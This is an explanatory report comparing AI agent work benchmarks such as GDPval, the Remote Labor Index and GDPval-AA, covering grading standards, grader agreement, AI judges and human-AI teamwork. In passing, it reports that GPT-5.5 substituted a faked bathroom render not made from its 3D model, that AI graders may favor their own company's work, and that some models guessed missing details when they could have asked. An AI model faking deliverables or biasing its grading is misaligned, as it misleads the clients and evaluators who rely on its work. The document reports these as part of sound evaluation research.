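About a quarter of the 48 freelancers used AI tools themselves. Those who used AI for a single step, such as finding ideas for a design, worked 24.3% faster than those who used none. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. These often-quoted figures rest on very few people. Only about 12 freelancers used AI, and three quarters of them used it for single steps, which leaves about three people in the slower group. The freelancers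 also chose how to use AI, and Wang and colleagues think the ones who delegated everything may have been less skilled at the task.

Wang and colleagues also tried deliberate teamwork on a data analysis task that Manus had failed because it couldn't navigate the folders. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than a person working alone. Manus would have scored zero on this task in a test of full autonomy, although it could do most of the work. This is one example, and the researchers already knew where the agent would get stuck.

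### Whether agents know when to ask

In that example, a person stepped in without being asked. In an ordinary job, the agent would have to notice that it was stuck and say so. The Remote Labor Index told agents not to ask questions, so its scores don't measure how well they recognize when they need help and ask for it.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), presents a Scale AI benchmark of 300 coding and database tasks. Annotators created three to five gaps in each task by removing information, making it ambiguous or adding a contradiction. In one database task, agents must count "quick pit stops" but aren't told how quick a stop has to be. Agents usually have to start working before they can discover the gaps, and they can't pass without resolving all of them.

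The agent can send questions to a tool, run by a language model, that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. If a question is about one of the missing details, the tool supplies that detail. Otherwise, it replies that the question is irrelevant.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model passed in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, had to ask |
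|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The pass rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because a task fails if even one gap is unresolved. Claude resolved 61% of the gaps in the database tasks. But the two GPT models resolved only 14% to 27% of the gaps in either kind of task, because they rarely asked questions and instead guessed the missing details.

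An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also measure how well it chooses its questions:

precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

recall = gaps resolved / all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. Claude had the highest score on the database tasks (57.5%) but the lowest on the coding tasks (29.9%).

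Ask-F1 penalizes useless questions but doesn't measure the burden they impose. The simulated colleague answers at once and is always right, whereas a real one may be in a meeting or may not know. Models' weakness at asking questions seems fixable. When Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to ask better questions, it passed more tasks, and the improvement carried over between coding and database tasks.

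*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) also uses scripted partners. It scores a model only on tasks the model can complete alone, so a failure in the team reflects the model's teamwork. This separates teamwork from ability better than Upwork's test does, but it can't show whether a human teammate would have saved time.

### What a fair comparison has to record

To find out whether an agent helps, researchers need to know how much time people spent, how good the final work was, and how people would have done without the agent. The time should include writing instructions, answering questions, reviewing drafts and making corrections. Waiting counts only if the person couldn't do anything else.

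For *CentaurEval*, Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) had 45 students and recent graduates each solve two coding tasks alone and two with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, with an hour per task. They checked the results with hidden tests. They also had Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4, attempt the benchmark's tasks by itself.

| Who did the work | Tasks passed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
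| Agent alone | 0.67% | 59.6 minutes |
| Person alone | 18.9% | 53.4 minutes |
| Person with agent | 31.1% | 46.5 minutes |

The average time fell by only 13%, but people also passed more tasks. Dividing the average time by the pass rate combines the two effects:

person alone: 53.4 / 0.189 = 283 minutes per passed task

person with agent: 46.5 / 0.311 = 150 minutes per passed task

By this measure, people with the agent were almost twice as productive. The numbers are rough, because Luo and colleagues count every failure as 60 minutes even if the person gave up sooner. They also designed the tasks to be too hard for AI alone and tedious for a person alone, so the benefit would probably be smaller for a mix of ordinary work. Still, the agent clearly helped people pass more tasks, even though it passed fewer than 1% of them by itself.

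Estimates of time saved can be biased if they count only finished work. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 50 designers and 50 product managers access to Figma Make, an AI design tool. Among those who finished the tasks, people with the tool took about 20% less time. But if the tool helped some slow workers finish when they would otherwise have given up, their long times would count only in the group with AI, and the true benefit would be larger. If the tool caused some people to give up, the true benefit could be smaller. Stewart and colleagues work for Figma, which sells the tool.

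Speed needs to be judged together with quality, and two studies that measured both had different results. In *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a small industry study, developers with an agent were no faster on any of the six tasks on the first of two test days, and their solutions were worse on four. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) found gains in both speed and quality. Administrators who manage access to company systems were 43% faster at the same level of accuracy when they had an agent built for that work, and their accuracy rose by 48% on average. An agent made for one narrow job may be easier to work with than a general one.

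A score for people working with AI depends on their instructions and training as well as on the model. In *Scaffolding Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a field experiment, some pairs of workers had to follow a structured procedure for using Microsoft's Copilot. Of these pairs, 34% produced a document that met the quality threshold, compared with 69% of the other pairs. The groups seem to have worked at different times of day, which may explain part of the gap.

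Without a human-only group, researchers have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate this for software that engineers had built with coding agents, and it treats the resulting time savings as an upper bound. Without AI, the engineers would have built less or something simpler, so they wouldn't have spent all the estimated hours.

Researchers are finding it harder to recruit people to work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, asked experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, then randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers from the original study and 4% less for new recruits, but both results are also consistent with AI making no difference.

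METR thinks the real speed-up was larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. Others ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, and then couldn't say how long each had taken.

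METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, or giving everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, which would stop developers from holding back particular tasks. But even more developers would probably refuse to join, since they might have to do all their work without AI.

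## Why win rates and client acceptance give different scores

Around February 2026, GPT-5.2's work matched or beat a professional's in 71% of comparisons on GDPval, but the model completed at most 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks, the setup the model ran in and the questions graders answered, and each of these differences could have contributed to the gap.

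No published study seems to have had graders judge the same deliverables by both standards, so the effect of the question graders are asked can only be estimated from studies that come close. The scores of three OpenAI models show that the gap is not unique to GPT-5.2.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Remote Labor Index, automation rate | Index projects completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% | 4 |
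| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% | 15 |

GPT-5.2 scored 32 points higher than GPT-5 on GDPval but completed only two more projects in the index. Perhaps much of GPT-5's work on GDPval was only slightly worse than the professional's, so a moderate improvement was enough to win. If most of its work on the index was far below what a client would accept, the same improvement would have made few more projects acceptable.

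### The type of work

Brand and Burnham describe GDPval's tasks as mostly research and writing, usually delivered as text or Microsoft Office files. The Remote Labor Index includes more animations, 3D models and other multimedia work, and they consider current models generally weak at such work. The early successes on the index fit this explanation, since agents did best on jobs they could finish with text, code or an image generator. Automation rates for each kind of work would test this more directly, but nobody seems to have published them.

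The index also excludes content writing. Suppose it had included such projects and GPT-5.2 had completed 90% of them. The share of writing projects, x, needed to raise its score to 71% would be:

0.9x + 0.025(1 − x) = 0.71

x = 78%

An index with that much writing would be a poor sample of freelance work, but it might look a lot like GDPval. The type of work could therefore explain most of the gap, but only if clients would accept nearly all of GPT-5.2's reports and spreadsheets, which is a big assumption.

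### Project length and time horizons

Brand and Burnham's other explanation for the gap was that the index's projects are longer, taking people 29 hours on average compared with about seven for GDPval's tasks. If length were the main reason, agents should do much better on the index's shorter projects.

The two scores vary differently with task length. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety grouped freelance projects by how long they had taken a person and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. On GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

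The variety of the index's projects probably explains the difference. A skilled person can transcribe a piece of music or playtest a game fairly quickly, but the Center says models still can't do these jobs. Models can finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, so a longer task may contain more of the same work and more chances to make a mistake.

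For this reason, the Center declines to report a time horizon for the index. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a curve of this form, with human time in hours:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(human time)

At a 50% chance of success the log-odds are zero, which gives:

time horizon = 2^(a/b) hours

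If a is 3 and b is 1, for example, the horizon is 8 hours. The method requires b to be clearly positive, meaning that longer tasks are harder. If a model completes 16% of projects at every length, b is zero and there is no length at which it succeeds half the time. If success rises with length, b is negative, and the formula gives the length above which the model succeeds more than half the time, whereas a time horizon should be the length below which it does.

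The flat pattern is based on few successes. Fable 5 had the most in July, with 38. About 16% of the projects also have no completion time. In a group of 50 projects, 8 successes would give a rate of 16%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 29%. A moderate decline in success rate with project length could easily go unnoticed in data like these, but one steep enough to explain the gap with GDPval would be much harder to miss.

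### Reasoning effort and software

GPT-5.2 had a better setup on GDPval than on the index, because OpenAI ran it at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting in ChatGPT Pro. Scale Labs lists two results for the index, 2.5% at medium effort and 2.08% at the default setting. These results differ by a single project, which is too little to estimate how much a higher effort setting would have helped.

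The software was also poorly suited to much of the index's work. Brand and Burnham point out that Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some agents used, so those agents had to use the less capable GIMP and FreeCAD. Agents working through a command line were told to use particular image, speech and video generators. Their videos came from Google's Veo 3, which often garbles text, so a low mark for a video could be partly due to Veo's errors.

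GPT-5.5's later result suggests that none of this mattered much. Even with the much stronger setup of July 2026, it completed only 6.3% of the projects. If GPT-5.2 would have done no better than GPT-5.5 in that setup, its weaker setup accounts for at most about 4 points of the 68-point gap.

### What graders have to decide

GDPval's graders say which deliverable they prefer. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators decide whether the AI's version is as good as the freelancer's and whether a reasonable client would accept it.

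In theory, the second requirement should add little, because if the freelancer's work is acceptable and the AI's is at least as good, the AI's should be acceptable too. Mazeika and colleagues describe the automation rate as the chance that the AI wins or ties against the human, judged by the index's own standards.

When graders choose between two pieces of work, strengths can make up for weaknesses. A grader might prefer a well laid out financial report to a plain one without noticing that its total is wrong, or might notice and still prefer it overall. A client can't use the report until someone corrects the total. On the index, one such flaw fails the project, however good the layout.

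Preference comparisons can also be stricter than client acceptance. If the AI's report is usable but the professional's is slightly more detailed, the AI loses, and the loss counts as much as if it had submitted an empty file.

An invented set of ten deliverables shows both effects:

| Number | The AI's work compared with the human's | Preferred or tied | Accepted and as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Better, with no serious flaws | Yes | Yes |
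| 1 | Equally good | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | More attractive, but with one fatal flaw | Yes | No |
| 2 | Usable, but slightly weaker | No | Depends on the evaluator |
| 2 | Plainly broken | No | No |

The win-or-tie rate is 60%. The automation rate is 30% if evaluators are strict about slightly weaker work and 50% if they are lenient. The result would also be 50% if graders asked only whether a client could use the work, but that would be because they ignored how good the human's version is, not because they were lenient.

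GDPval's data suggest that its scores would be higher if experts were asked only whether the work was usable. GPT-5 won or tied about 39% of its comparisons, but the experts' severity ratings imply that about 82% of its deliverables were usable, assuming all of its winning work was.

Client acceptance isn't always a stricter standard than preference. The index is strict because the AI's work must be acceptable and match a professional's.

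However, some of the winning work may have been unusable, since the experts rated only the losses. Fatal flaws could explain the whole gap between GPT-5.2's two scores only if about 96% of the work that graders liked at least as much as the human's were unacceptable to a client. That is hard to believe, because the graders were professionals who spent over an hour on each comparison.

### The same work under two standards

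Some studies have judged the same AI work in two ways, but none compared a preference with client acceptance. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to GDPval in the kind of work it covers. It has 100 tasks, built with 502 current and former investment bankers, such as valuing a company or preparing a client pitch. The tasks took bankers five hours on average, and the agents had to deliver Excel models, slides and reports.

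GPT-5.4, the best of nine models, met a little over half of the rubric criteria, but bankers rated none of its work ready to send to a client. The same model had a win-or-tie rate of 83% on GDPval, which has similar files and a similar median task length. This is the best evidence that models can score very low even on tasks that involve neither multimedia work nor long projects.

It doesn't show that the question alone lowers a score from 83% to zero. The banking tasks often require several files that must agree with one another, and an agent that fails nearly half of the criteria has done fairly poor work by any standard. "Client-ready" is also a high bar for a junior banker's work, since a senior banker would normally review it first.

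METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) gives a less extreme result for software. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 code contributions by AI agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. After METR adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, about half of the contributions that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests were not good enough for them to accept. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments.

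If half of the work GPT-5.2 won or tied with on GDPval would likewise fail with a client, the model's score would drop from 71% to about 35%, which is still 14 times its score on the index. This is only a rough guide, because automatic tests are not human preferences. But it suggests that the difference in grading could account for about half of the 68-point gap, with most of the rest due to the work itself.

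A small change in the pass mark can also affect scores. In *JoyFrontBench* (2026), a benchmark of website coding, the average pass rate fell from 58% to 45% when the threshold rose from 0.75 to 0.90. Agents had to meet every mandatory criterion at both thresholds, so the drop came entirely from allowing fewer optional criteria to fail.

### Ties and weak human work

The treatment of ties can't explain the gap, because both benchmarks count a tie as a success. Even if ties didn't count as successes, GPT-5.2 would still have won 50% of its GDPval comparisons.

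But a tie can also mean that both pieces of work are bad. Suppose a professional's price quote and an AI's quote both have the wrong total. A GDPval grader who finds them equally bad can call it a tie, and the AI gets credit for a quote that nobody should send. If the AI's quote is easier to read, it may win. On the index, the same quote should fail because a client wouldn't accept it.

Mazeika and colleagues tried to avoid this situation by keeping only projects in which a reasonable client would accept the freelancer's work, and in most of them a client had paid for it. The work can still have small flaws, and evaluators excuse the same flaws in the AI's version. A careless freelancer therefore makes a project easier for the AI to pass, but only up to the point where the client would send the work back.

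GDPval's reviewers checked its tasks several times, so badly flawed reference deliverables are probably uncommon. Still, a win rate depends on the quality of the human work the AI is compared with. If a busy professional had spent half as long on a report, the AI might have won more often with the same work.

### Why the Remote Labor Index dropped rubrics

A rubric can check for fatal flaws, such as a wrong total or a file that won't open. Mazeika and colleagues still dropped rubrics because work could meet every criterion and not be professional.

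The apartment project shows how this can happen. The brief asks for at least three pictures of each bathroom design, at least 1,200 pixels on the long side, with one view from above. These requirements are easy to check with a rubric, and pictures from an image generator could meet them. The brief also requires textures in the 3D file, so a carefully written rubric would have caught part of what was wrong with GPT-5.5's 3D model. But it would have caught the faked render only if the rubric's author had thought to check that the picture came from the 3D model.

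An evaluator who compares whole deliverables doesn't need to predict every fault. Mazeika and colleagues liken their approach to reviewing a scientific paper or a grant application, where the reviewer reads all of it and then looks closely at whatever seems doubtful. The approach is also faster when the work is bad, because the evaluator can reject it without going through a long checklist.

The drawback is that two evaluators may reject the same work for different reasons, or disagree about how much a fault matters. More detailed rubrics reduce that disagreement, but their scores still don't show whether a client would accept the work. Lau and colleagues gave most banking tasks more than 100 criteria, weighted from 1 for "nice to have" to 10 for "critical", yet bankers would never have sent a client the work that scored just over half.

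### How much the graders agree

GDPval's graders agreed 71% of the time and the Remote Labor Index's evaluators 94.4% of the time, but these figures are not comparable. GDPval scores each verdict H as 1 if the grader prefers the AI's work, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the grader prefers the human's. For two graders:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

If one grader picks a win and the other a tie, that therefore counts as half an agreement. Graders can also agree by chance. If two graders both gave GPT-5 its actual shares of wins, ties and losses but assigned them at random, their agreement would be about 53%. A figure of 71% is only somewhat higher.

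*MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, corrects for luck with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For GDPval this gives (0.71 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or about 0.38. The result is approximate because the 71% is an average over all the models, and graders agreed more about weak models' work. Patwardhan and colleagues consider the usual versions of kappa less suitable for their data because their scores are ordered, with a tie in the middle. The calculation here gives half credit for ties, which addresses most of that objection.

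On the index, luck alone produces very high agreement because so little work passes. If two evaluators each passed 2.5% of projects at random, they would agree this often:

0.025² + 0.975² = 95.1%

That is slightly more than the reported 94.4%. The evaluators were surely not guessing, since plainly broken work is easy to reject. But we can't tell from the 94.4% whether they agreed about the few deliverables that might have been good enough. Mazeika and colleagues revised their instructions until agreement reached at least 85%, which is easier to reach than it sounds when nearly every deliverable fails.

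A more useful figure would be how often a second evaluator passes work that the first one passed. If each evaluator passed 5% of the work and they disagreed about 5.6% of it, both would pass only 2.2%, so the second evaluator would confirm fewer than half of the first one's passes. Such disagreement affects the final score less because evaluators decide by majority vote and the authors check every accepted project.

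The index's Elo comparisons allow a fairer comparison with GDPval, because evaluators choose between two deliverables or call them equal. They gave the same verdict 56.9% of the time and opposite verdicts 5.9% of the time. By GDPval's formula, with half credit for the rest, their agreement was:

56.9% + 0.5 × 37.2% = 75.5%

This is close to GDPval's 71%, so the index's evaluators don't seem much more consistent when making a similar kind of choice.

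Random mistakes by GDPval's graders are also unlikely to have raised GPT-5.2's score, because such mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%. If the model should have won or tied 75% of the time and graders gave the opposite verdict in 15% of cases, its score would be 67.5%. A shared bias, such as a preference for attractive formatting, could raise the score, and high agreement among graders would not rule it out.

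### What 50 checks can rule out

On the index, the more important question is how much acceptable work the evaluators rejected. The authors' recheck of 50 projects found no wrong rejections. If the true share were e, the chance of finding none would be (1 − e)^50. The largest value that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence satisfies:

(1 − e)^50 = 0.05

e = 5.8%

Applied to the 97.5% of projects that the best agent failed in October 2025, this would allow a true automation rate of:

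2.5% + 0.058 × 97.5% = 8.2%

So the check alone could not rule out a rate more than three times the published one. The real error was probably much smaller, because most of the failures were obvious. Bringing the limit down to 1% would have taken about 300 checks without a mistake. Even 8.2% is far below GPT-5.2's 71% on GDPval, so wrong rejections don't explain the gap.

The same error rate would matter less for recent models. It would raise Fable 5.2's score from 41.3% to 44.7%. But the 50 checks covered work from 2025, when evaluators could often reject a project at a glance. Nobody seems to have published a similar check of newer work that comes much closer to being acceptable.

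## Whether AI models can grade the work

Human grading is slow enough to limit which models get tested. At the 2025 average of 11.4 minutes per project, three evaluators need a combined total of about 137 hours to grade one agent on the whole Remote Labor Index. For GDPval, OpenAI used 1,980 comparisons per model, and each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI's newest human-graded GDPval scores are from April 2026, and Anthropic's November list of Remote Labor Index scores does not include Gemini 4 Carbon. By contrast, a version of GDPval graded by AI models ranked Claude Fable 5.2 within weeks of its release.

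AI grading works best on narrow questions, such as whether an answer in APEX-Agents gives the right ratio. Judging whether a client would accept an animation is much harder.

### GDPval's automated grader

Patwardhan and colleagues trained a grader, based on GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, to compare two deliverables the way an expert would. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

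The five-point gap is larger than it looks because chance alone would produce about 53% agreement on GPT-5's work. The experts' agreement was about 18 points above that level, and the automated grader's was about 13 points above it, or roughly 70% as much. This comparison is rough because the level of chance agreement differs from model to model.

Agreement also doesn't show whether the grader's mistakes favor one side. With a tie counted as half a win, the average disagreement limits how far the automated win rate can be from the human one:

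largest possible gap = 1 − 0.657 = 34 points

If the automated grader's mistakes favor the AI as often as they count against it, they cancel out, and the grader gives the AI about the same win rate as the experts do. If the mistakes all favor the AI, the grader's win rate is 34 points too high. Experts have biases too, but OpenAI averages the verdicts of many experts, whereas an automated grader may repeat the same bias on every task.

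There is some evidence that the automated grader favors OpenAI models' work. It agreed less with experts about the work of capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models often favor their own answers. Experts also disagree more with one another about strong models, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. But the grader came closest to the experts' level of agreement with one another on other companies' models, which suggests that this difficulty isn't the whole explanation.

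The grader can't reliably handle 12 of the 220 public tasks. It has no internet access, so it can't grade a task that involves finding and downloading music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three software tasks. It also struggles with sounds other than speech, and it lacks some of the fonts that professionals used, so their documents may look different from what a client would see. The 65.7% figure excludes these 12 tasks and any comparison in which the grader crashed.

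OpenAI made the grader public as a cheaper option but still recommends human experts.

### The Remote Labor Index judge

The Center for AI Safety built a judging agent that does much more of what a human evaluator does. It opens both the AI's and the freelancer's files in real applications, inspects them as a client would, and decides whether the client would accept the AI's work.

The Center first tried the judge on work by Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Manus 1.6 Max. Human evaluators had accepted 3.3% of this work, so the Center set a single cutoff for all projects that made the judge accept about the same share. It then applied the same cutoff to work by two newer models. The project counts in the table are inferred from the percentages.

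| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models together | 3.3% (32 of 960) | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) |

The judge accepted 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times the 15 that people accepted, so at least 28 of its acceptances were wrong. For Opus 4.8, at least 25 of the judge's 45 acceptances were wrong. Other reasonable cutoffs gave similar results.

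The judge still ranked the models well. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human scores, where 1 would mean the same order. However, there were only six models, four earlier and two newer, and swapping two separate pairs of neighbors in a list of six would lower the correlation from 1 to 0.89. The judge clearly separated the newer models from the older ones, but this is weaker evidence that it could rank two models of similar ability.

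### Why the cutoff stopped working

The judge can match the human acceptance rate on old work even if it wrongly accepts some projects and wrongly rejects about as many others.

An invented example shows how this can fail on newer work. Suppose the judge never accepts plainly broken work, but accepts 30% of work that looks good and has a serious flaw, and 60% of truly acceptable work. The table applies these rates to 100 projects from an older model and 100 from a newer one.

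| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Plainly broken | 93 | 50 |
| Looks good but has a serious flaw | 4 | 43 |
| Acceptable | 3 | 7 |
| Accepted by the judge | 3.0 | 17.1 |

The judge's score for the older model is exactly right because the 1.2 flawed projects it accepts are offset by the 1.2 good ones it rejects. The newer model produces far more work with hidden flaws, so its score is more than twice the true rate of 7%, even though the judge is no worse at telling good work from flawed work.

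According to the Center, the judge fails because grading requires the computer skills that agents are weakest at, such as those needed to catch GPT-5.5's substituted bathroom render.

The July 2026 setup may have added to the problem, because the new models had already revised their work for a critic agent, which the earlier models don't appear to have had. The remaining flaws were therefore more likely to be ones that an AI reviewer misses, and the judge probably misses many of the same ones.

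A higher cutoff could lower the judge's scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 to match those from human graders. But the Center would need human grades to find the right cutoff, and might need a new one when the next models' work looks even better.

### How GDPval-AA works

GDPval-AA, run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but compares AI models' work with that of other AI models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the current version, 2.1. Each model does every task once, with a limit of 250 turns, in the same scaffold, which has web search and a tool for running code.

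For each comparison, the software picks one judge from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. The judge receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions, labeled A and B at random, and decides which better responds to the task. Tasks with audio or video always go to Gemini.

The judge reads documents as text and images and doesn't work with them in their original programs, so it might not notice that a spreadsheet that looks right breaks when a client changes an input.

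The first comparisons pair models widely, and later ones mostly pair models with similar ratings, because a match between a very strong and a very weak model reveals little. Artificial Analysis then fits Elo scores with a method called Crowd-BT, which allows for unreliable judges. In its usual form, if p is the chance that A deserves to win and q is the chance that the judge gets a comparison right:

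chance that the judge prefers A = q × p + (1 − q) × (1 − p)

Under the ordinary Elo formula, a model with a 100-point lead has a 64% chance of winning a comparison. If the judge is right 90% of the time, the chance that it picks that model falls to 0.9 × 0.64 + 0.1 × 0.36, or about 61%. Accounting for the judge's errors therefore produces larger gaps between models from the same verdicts.

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* with 1866 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are about ±26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Fable 5.2 was sixth with 1830.

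### Why these scores don't show parity with humans

The first version of GDPval-AA included no human work, so it couldn't give a win rate against professionals, as Brand and Burnham pointed out. Opus 4.6 scored well above GPT-5.2 on it, and they took this as a sign that Opus 4.6 might beat the 74% record on the official, human-graded test, though they could not estimate by how much.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a second version that set human performance at 1000 points, but its announcement didn't explain how it had measured the human level. GPT-5.5 scored 1531. By the ordinary Elo formula, graders should then prefer its work to a professional's at these odds:

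10^((1531 − 1000)/400) = 21 to 1, or about 95.5% of the time

OpenAI's human graders gave the same model a win-or-tie rate of 84.9% at the same reasoning setting. That corresponds to a lead of at most 300 points, because Elo counts a tie as half a win. Different tools may explain part of the gap, but the judges probably also overrated the AI's work compared with the professionals'. Fable 5's score of 1818 would mean graders preferred its work 99% of the time, which is hard to believe.

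Version 2.1 no longer uses the human level to fix the scale. Instead, it gives one AI model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a score of 1600. Opus 5.5's score of 1866 therefore puts it 266 points ahead of DeepSeek's model, not 866 points ahead of a professional.

Artificial Analysis has also removed GDPval-AA from its main index of model intelligence, though it still publishes the scores separately.

### Favoring their own work

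A panel of judges from different companies reduces the effect of self-preference but doesn't remove it. Suppose Claude Opus 5 picks Anthropic's models 10 percentage points too often and judges a third of their matches. Those models' overall share of wins then rises by 3.3 percentage points, which equals about 23 Elo points between otherwise equal models. That is more than the 10 Elo points between first and third place in November.

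The rankings don't suggest that judges strongly favor models from their own company. Anthropic has a judge on the panel and nine of the top 15 entries, some of them the same model at different settings. But OpenAI also has a judge and has no model in the top 15, while Meta and Kimi have no judge and are level with the leader. In the benchmark's first version, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge, yet GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 took the top two places, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

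Artificial Analysis tested for self-preference on its version of Harvey's legal benchmark, where three models grade each piece of work, and found very little. But those models check the work against specific criteria, and a model asked which of two reports is better has more room to favor a familiar style.

### Polished work with mistakes

Human graders can favor work that looks good too, and The Decoder suspects GDPval's experts did. A grader trained to imitate those experts could learn the same preference.

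AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of office work, scores presentation separately from the quality of the analysis and from whether the work meets a rubric. This makes it easier to see when a model is ahead because of presentation, although the main score combines all three. But the judge that checks the rubric isn't given the source files. It is instructed to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, so a precise citation to a document that doesn't support the claim could still pass.

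The current version of the legal benchmark addresses this problem more directly. One model lists statements that seem to contradict the case documents or have no basis in them, quoting the evidence. A second model reviews each alleged error and can dismiss it. If any serious fabrication remains, the work scores zero on that task, regardless of its rubric score. Artificial Analysis introduced this check after Harvey found in its studies that when experts compared two thorough answers, invented facts were a main reason they preferred one over the other.

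The check covers only the documents in the case, so it wouldn't catch a misreading of the law itself.

### Where AI graders are useful

AI graders seem better at ranking models than at measuring how good the models' work is. When Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the grader models for its main index in August, scores rose slightly and the rankings stayed largely the same. A developer can use such a grader to check cheaply whether a new model is probably better than the last one, or to choose among drafts. Patwardhan and colleagues, for example, had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four versions of GPT-5's work.

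People still need to grade the work to support a claim that AI can do a certain share of jobs, but an AI judge could reduce how much they have to grade. For GPT-5.5, people could have checked only the 43 projects that the Remote Labor Index judge accepted. This would take 43 hours if three evaluators each spent the full 20 minutes on every project.

Evaluators would also need to check some of the 197 projects the judge rejected, since some may be acceptable. Suppose the judge's 43 acceptances include all 15 projects that people accepted, and people check 50 of the rejected projects and find none acceptable. As many as 5.8% of the rejected projects, or about 11, could still be acceptable. The evaluators would have graded 93 projects instead of 240, and could conclude that GPT-5.5's automation rate is between 6% and 11%.

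## What the benchmarks leave out of real jobs

Brand and Burnham argued in February 2026 that an AI that scored 100% on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents still might not be able to hold down a job. The top scores were then 74%, 4% and 30%. Their argument is more relevant now that the top scores are 85%, 41% and 84%, although the APEX-Agents score is on revised tasks.

### Delegating tasks and automating jobs

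Brand and Burnham base their argument on how the benchmarks present work. The agent gets one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands over one set of files, and the score covers only that part of the job. Somebody has already decided what needs doing, collected the material and written the request. In a real job, somebody would also have to check the result and act on it.

Brand and Burnham think that if AI became very good at that part, professionals would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. They compare the three benchmarks to SWE-bench Verified, which tests a narrow part of programmers' work. They expect AI to become more useful as scores rise, but mainly as an assistant for separate tasks.

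How much difference this makes depends on the job. Let s be the share of working time that a person spends on benchmark-like tasks, and r the time it takes to delegate and check such a task, as a share of the time it takes by hand:

time needed with AI = (1 − s) + s × r

Suppose a lawyer spends 40% of the week on tasks like those in the benchmarks, and delegating them to an AI model and checking the results takes a quarter as long as doing them. The lawyer then needs 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70% of the original time. For a freelancer whose whole job is one self-contained project, such tasks make up nearly all of the work, so the figure is about 25%.

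These numbers are invented, but they show that AI can threaten jobs without automating any whole job. A firm with ten such lawyers could do the same work with seven, or it could keep more of them and take on more work. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) points out that lower costs can raise demand enough for employment in an industry to grow. This firm would need 43% more work to keep all ten lawyers busy.

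Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, had argued in October 2025 that an AI able to do all current remote work could probably do new jobs too. They reasoned that AI developers are trying to automate intelligence in general, not one task at a time. If they are right, such an AI could also take over much of the planning and checking.

They are describing an AI that can do *all* remote work, though, and acknowledge that an agent could complete every project in the index and still do worse than people at the work the index excludes. So the disagreement is mostly about whether the excluded work needs different skills. A person who could do all 240 projects, from 3D animation to music arrangement, could surely learn a company's procedures in a few weeks, but an AI's abilities may not go together the way a person's do. It might be excellent at the projects and still learn poorly on the job.

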